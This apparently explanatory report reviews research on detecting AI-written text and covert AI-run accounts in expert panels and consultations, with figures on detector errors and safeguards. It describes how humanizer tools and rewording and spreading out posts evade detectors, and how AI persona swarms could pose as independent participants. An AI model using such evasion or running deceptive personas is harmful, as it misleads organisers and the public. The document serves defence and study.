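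Commercial detectors seem to do better on short passages. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of human passages under 50 words in any of four genres. GPTZero's rate was similar, but it missed 12 percent of the short Amazon reviews by Claude Opus 4 and 13 percent of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same collection of texts. Some tools cannot process very short answers. In one of the surveys of software engineers examined in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), 47 answers that the researchers considered genuine were too short for their detector.

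How well detection works also depends on which model wrote the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Binoculars ranked a GPT-4o Reddit comment as more likely to be AI than a human one 94 percent of the time, but only 70 percent of the time when the comment came from the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Guessing would give 50 percent.

### Edited and non-native English

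A detector can correctly identify that a model edited a text and still misidentify a human writer as a model. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. Neither detector flagged any of the unedited abstracts from the earlier period, so the edits must have caused the flags there. The instructions allowed more than grammar correction, and lighter edits might produce fewer flags.

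Karr and colleagues then ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. Both detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of the results. Pangram had performed well against another humanizer, StealthGPT, in Jabarian and Imas' tests a year earlier, so its resistance to one tool is weak evidence that it will resist another. An expert who openly uses AI to tidy a rationale could therefore be more likely to trigger a flag than an operator who pays to disguise AI text.

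In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) cite a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of English essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, compared with 5.1 percent of essays by American schoolchildren. The usual explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, as AI text tends to be. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native speakers in three newer detectors for Czech, where learners' grammatical mistakes make their writing less predictable.

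The old finding may therefore not hold for every language or every current detector, but some detectors are still useless on this kind of writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0 percent for Binoculars to 100 percent for a simple measure of word predictability. Professional human editing lowered the rate for MAGE from 16.7 to 7.6 percent but raised it for LastDE+ from 19.9 to 27.3 percent. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can show how much detectors disagree but cannot measure bias against non-native speakers.

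The effect of a writer's first language on a detector's results can also depend on the text's length. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most panel rationales are that short. Before using a detector to accuse anyone, organisers of an international panel would do well to test it on rationales that similar people wrote for panels held before 2022.

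### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag also depends on how many participants are false. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments and uses a detector that catches 90 percent of the false ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones.

| | 5 percent of comments are false | 0.5 percent are false |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 50 | 5 |
| False comments flagged | 45 | 4.5 |
| Real comments flagged | 9.5 | 9.95 |
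| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

If *p* is the share of comments that are false, the share of flags that are right is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

The agency does not know *p*, so it cannot tell from the flags alone which column it is in.

Honest use of AI makes this worse. Suppose 100 of the 950 real commenters in the middle column had asked a model to polish their comments, and the detector flagged 64 percent of those, the lower of Pangram's two rates in Karr and colleagues' test. It would then flag about 73 real comments and the 45 fake ones, so only 38 percent of the flags would be right.

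A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent has an 18 percent chance of flagging at least one genuine expert on an honest panel of twenty. If everyone writes a new rationale in each of three rounds, and the errors are independent, the chance is about 45 percent. A flag is still a useful reason to telephone the panelist, which takes little effort with only twenty people.

### Accounts that act alike

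Researchers studying manipulation on Twitter in the 2010s first tried to identify individual bots from each account's features and behaviour. As campaigns began to mix automated and human accounts, researchers turned to detecting groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, trace this history from the study of spammers who jointly pushed the same content into a trending topic to the use of networks that linked accounts by suspiciously similar posts, hashtags or timing. These methods suited repetitive campaigns, but they always needed care because fans, activists and people sharing a joke also act together without a central organiser.

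Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (published in *Science* in January 2026) that language models remove the repetition found in older influence operations. They describe "swarms" of AI-run personas that keep an identity and a memory, pursue a shared goal in different words, post at irregular times and adjust to the replies they get. Their example of an older operation is the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

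*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) warns about swarms and makes proposals, but does not test a swarm. It notes that the components already exist, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested whether detectors could find campaigns with some of these features. They took messages from up to 195 real channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added 5, 10 or 20 false channels with posts written by a language model. Each day, a false channel published ten ordinary posts as cover and either one or four posts promoting an invented story. The table shows the probability that a detector ranked a false channel as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 0.5.

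| What the detector looked for | When the campaign did it | When the campaign avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Posts with similar meaning | 1.00, with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94, with one a day |

To evade the first two detectors, the campaign only had to reword its posts and spread them over six hours. It evaded a detector of shared links just as easily, by leaving out the links. Similarity of meaning was much harder to hide, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

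The detector scored a respectable 0.87 to 0.94 on quiet campaigns, but real channels far outnumbered false ones. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one false channel. To catch 80 percent of the false channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag about 17 percent of the real ones, or about 32 real channels for eight false ones. It flagged 30 percent of real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones, mostly because some kinds of channel repeat the same sources.

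These campaigns followed a script and did not react to attempts to detect them, so a real swarm could be harder to find. On the other hand, every false channel was new, and a lack of account history can expose an operator, as it may have done on r/ChangeMyView.

A further experiment placed the campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model ran all the channels. Every detector failed, because the ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as closely as real ones do. Detection could fail on a panel for a similar reason if most honest members draft with the same few models. Some of the simulated channels also repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of them as members of the campaign. Organisers who search a panel for people making the same argument might likewise accuse experts whom a false panelist had persuaded.

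### Agreement that is too close

Covert participants may be detectable from their answers even when wording and timing reveal nothing. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for patterns that independent people would be very unlikely to produce, which Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* calls "statistically unlikely consensus". Deciding what counts as unlikely is difficult, since people also agree because they are right or have read the same evidence.

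Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, avoid this problem by comparing a suspected group with other groups from the same pool. They remove the group's reviews, work out which papers the conference would then have accepted, and record how much the result changes. They repeat this with 200 random groups of the same size. If almost none of the random groups changes the result as much, the suspected group's influence is unusual. Two further versions of the test measure how the group scores its rivals and how much reviewers disagree about its papers.

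In simulations based on real reviews, the test wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of honest groups. It reliably detected most kinds of collusion once there were about 20 colluders in data from ICLR 2021, or about 25 in a smaller dataset with 136 reviewers. It failed once colluders made up half the pool, because their behavior was then the norm. The simulated colluders were people promoting one another's papers, and AI accounts that push one conclusion might leave a different pattern.

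Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, made tiny changes to the pictures in multiple-choice questions so that AI assistants tended to choose a particular wrong answer. A student who gives many of those wrong answers has probably copied from an assistant. For a 20-question assignment, they calculate that the test would catch at least 95 percent of students who copied throughout and wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 of the rest. Even if only 1 percent of students copied, about 92 percent of flagged students would have done so.

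That figure assumes that honest students make their mistakes independently, which may not hold if a teacher has taught the whole class the same misconception. The method also needs questions with known answers, and a Delphi study has few of those. Several experts who give the same surprising forecast may have knowledge that the others lack.

### Why a panel of twenty gives little to work with

In the Telegram experiment, each false channel published at least 11 posts a day for two weeks, while a Delphi panelist might write half a dozen short rationales in total. Similar content and timing are normal on a panel, because all the panelists answer the same questions and many will reply just after the organisers send a reminder.

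Searching for an unknown group makes false alarms almost certain. The earlier example had four sockpuppets on a panel of 24. A panel that size contains 10,626 possible groups of four, so a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest groups would flag about 106 of them even if the panel had no sockpuppets. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) makes the general point that nobody can confidently identify a colluding group if honest groups of the same size look the same.

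Agreement on one question is hardly evidence of coordination. If three quarters of experts would support a statement anyway, four honest ones chosen at random will all support it about 32 percent of the time. Agreement across many questions is stronger evidence. If twenty experts each judge twenty statements of this kind independently, the chance that at least one pair gives identical answers throughout is less than 2 percent, so a matching pair would deserve a closer look. But an operator who cares about only one statement can avoid such a match by letting its accounts disagree on the other nineteen.

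### Checking the person

Organisers of a small panel can usually learn more by checking who its members are than by analysing what they write. The simplest check is to choose the experts first and invite each by name, at an address found independently. Asking people to reply from a university or company account adds some protection, because somebody at the institution has presumably met them, but it excludes retired and independent experts and many of the patients medical panels want to hear from.

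A live interview tests whether a person can explain an answer and respond to follow-up questions. It is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it can disadvantage people who are working in a second language or find such calls difficult. An interviewer who judges by whether someone "seems natural" will repeat the mistakes people made about their AI teammates. Asking about the substance of the rationale would be fairer.

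None of this works for a forecasting platform or consultation with thousands of participants. A personhood credential is meant for such cases. An issuer checks once that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid one without giving their name. The website receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. A second account would produce the same code, so the site can refuse it. Because the codes differ between sites, two sites cannot compare them to track someone.

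Schroeder and colleagues support this combination of verification and anonymity but warn that proof of being human is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identification. Biometric checks such as iris scans create privacy risks, and people can't replace their irises after a leak. Real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Operators can also hijack verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest reverifying people periodically and charging a symbolic fee.

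A fee would deter fake accounts more in consultations than on panels. At five dollars an account, 20,000 false commenters would cost $100,000, while four sockpuppets on a panel would cost $20. But even $100,000 is small beside the $4.2 million the broadband coalition spent on its net neutrality campaign.

A credential also doesn't stop a verified person from copying a model's answers. Xu and Malkin recorded survey respondents' keystrokes, mouse activity and switches between browser tabs, and recommend tracking keystrokes and asking people about AI use. Wang and colleagues found that combining behavioural clues improved a detector's ranking score by an average of 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who reads the answer off a phone and types it in would leave fewer of these clues.

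Senior experts may well refuse to let a survey record every keystroke. Asking them whether they used a model is less intrusive and gets some honest answers, as it did in ICML's anonymous survey. Karr and colleagues suggest looking at drafts and asking authors to explain their work. On a panel, a ten-minute conversation about the expert's rationale would serve much the same purpose. It might not expose an expert who has read the model's argument and now believes it, but that expert is at least prepared to defend the answer.

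### Limiting the damage without finding anyone

Organisers can also assume that some false participants will get in and choose aggregation rules that limit their influence. In the example of twenty experts, four sockpuppets answering 90 raised the mean from 40 to 48.3 but the median only to 44. Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest answers before averaging, also gives 44 if the organisers drop four answers from each end. If they drop only two from each end, two false answers remain and the result is 46.8, so they need to drop at least as many from each end as they expect to be false. If the sockpuppets answer 50 instead, dropping four from each end gives 42.5, slightly closer to the experts' 40 than the median's 44.

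These figures are arithmetic and need no experiment, but they leave out the pull that a shifted result has on real panelists.

Weighting by track record works well against new accounts. If each expert has a weight of 1 and each sockpuppet a weight of 0.1, the four answers of 90 raise the mean only to 41. But if the sockpuppets have built up track records that give them a weight of 2 each, they raise it to 54.3, which is further than with no weighting. This is a realistic danger now that the best bots forecast about as well as professionals. A Delphi study has no track records, and if organisers tried to create them with test questions, the language model might score highest.

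Another approach gives less weight to people who seem to copy. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) estimates which paid online workers copied their answers from others, so that those answers don't count as independent support. The basic version of the method assumes that honest workers who are wrong are equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers, so a shared error suggests copying. But experts trained in the same field are more likely to make the same errors, so the method could easily misclassify experts who share a school of thought as sockpuppets.

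Organisers who keep everyone's first answers can undo influence they discover late, as ICLR did after its leak, though nobody measured how that affected accuracy. Organisers can also publish the first-round median beside the final one. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on what happened between rounds, but a large gap doesn't prove manipulation, since good arguments should also change people's answers. The first-round median still reflects any false answers that nobody has removed.

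Some designs have been tried against real or simulated opponents. Averaging the payout price largely worked against manipulators on Polymarket. Limits on length and speed eliminated AI's lead over coached debaters, though this was in live chats rather than on a panel.

However, a length limit makes detection harder, because a 100-word rationale gives a text classifier little to analyse and leaves less text for a humanizer to disguise. Organisers could ask each panelist for a longer explanation in private, check it, and circulate only a short summary. They would need to write the summaries themselves, or at least compare them with the originals, because a panelist who writes both can put the persuasive part in the summary.
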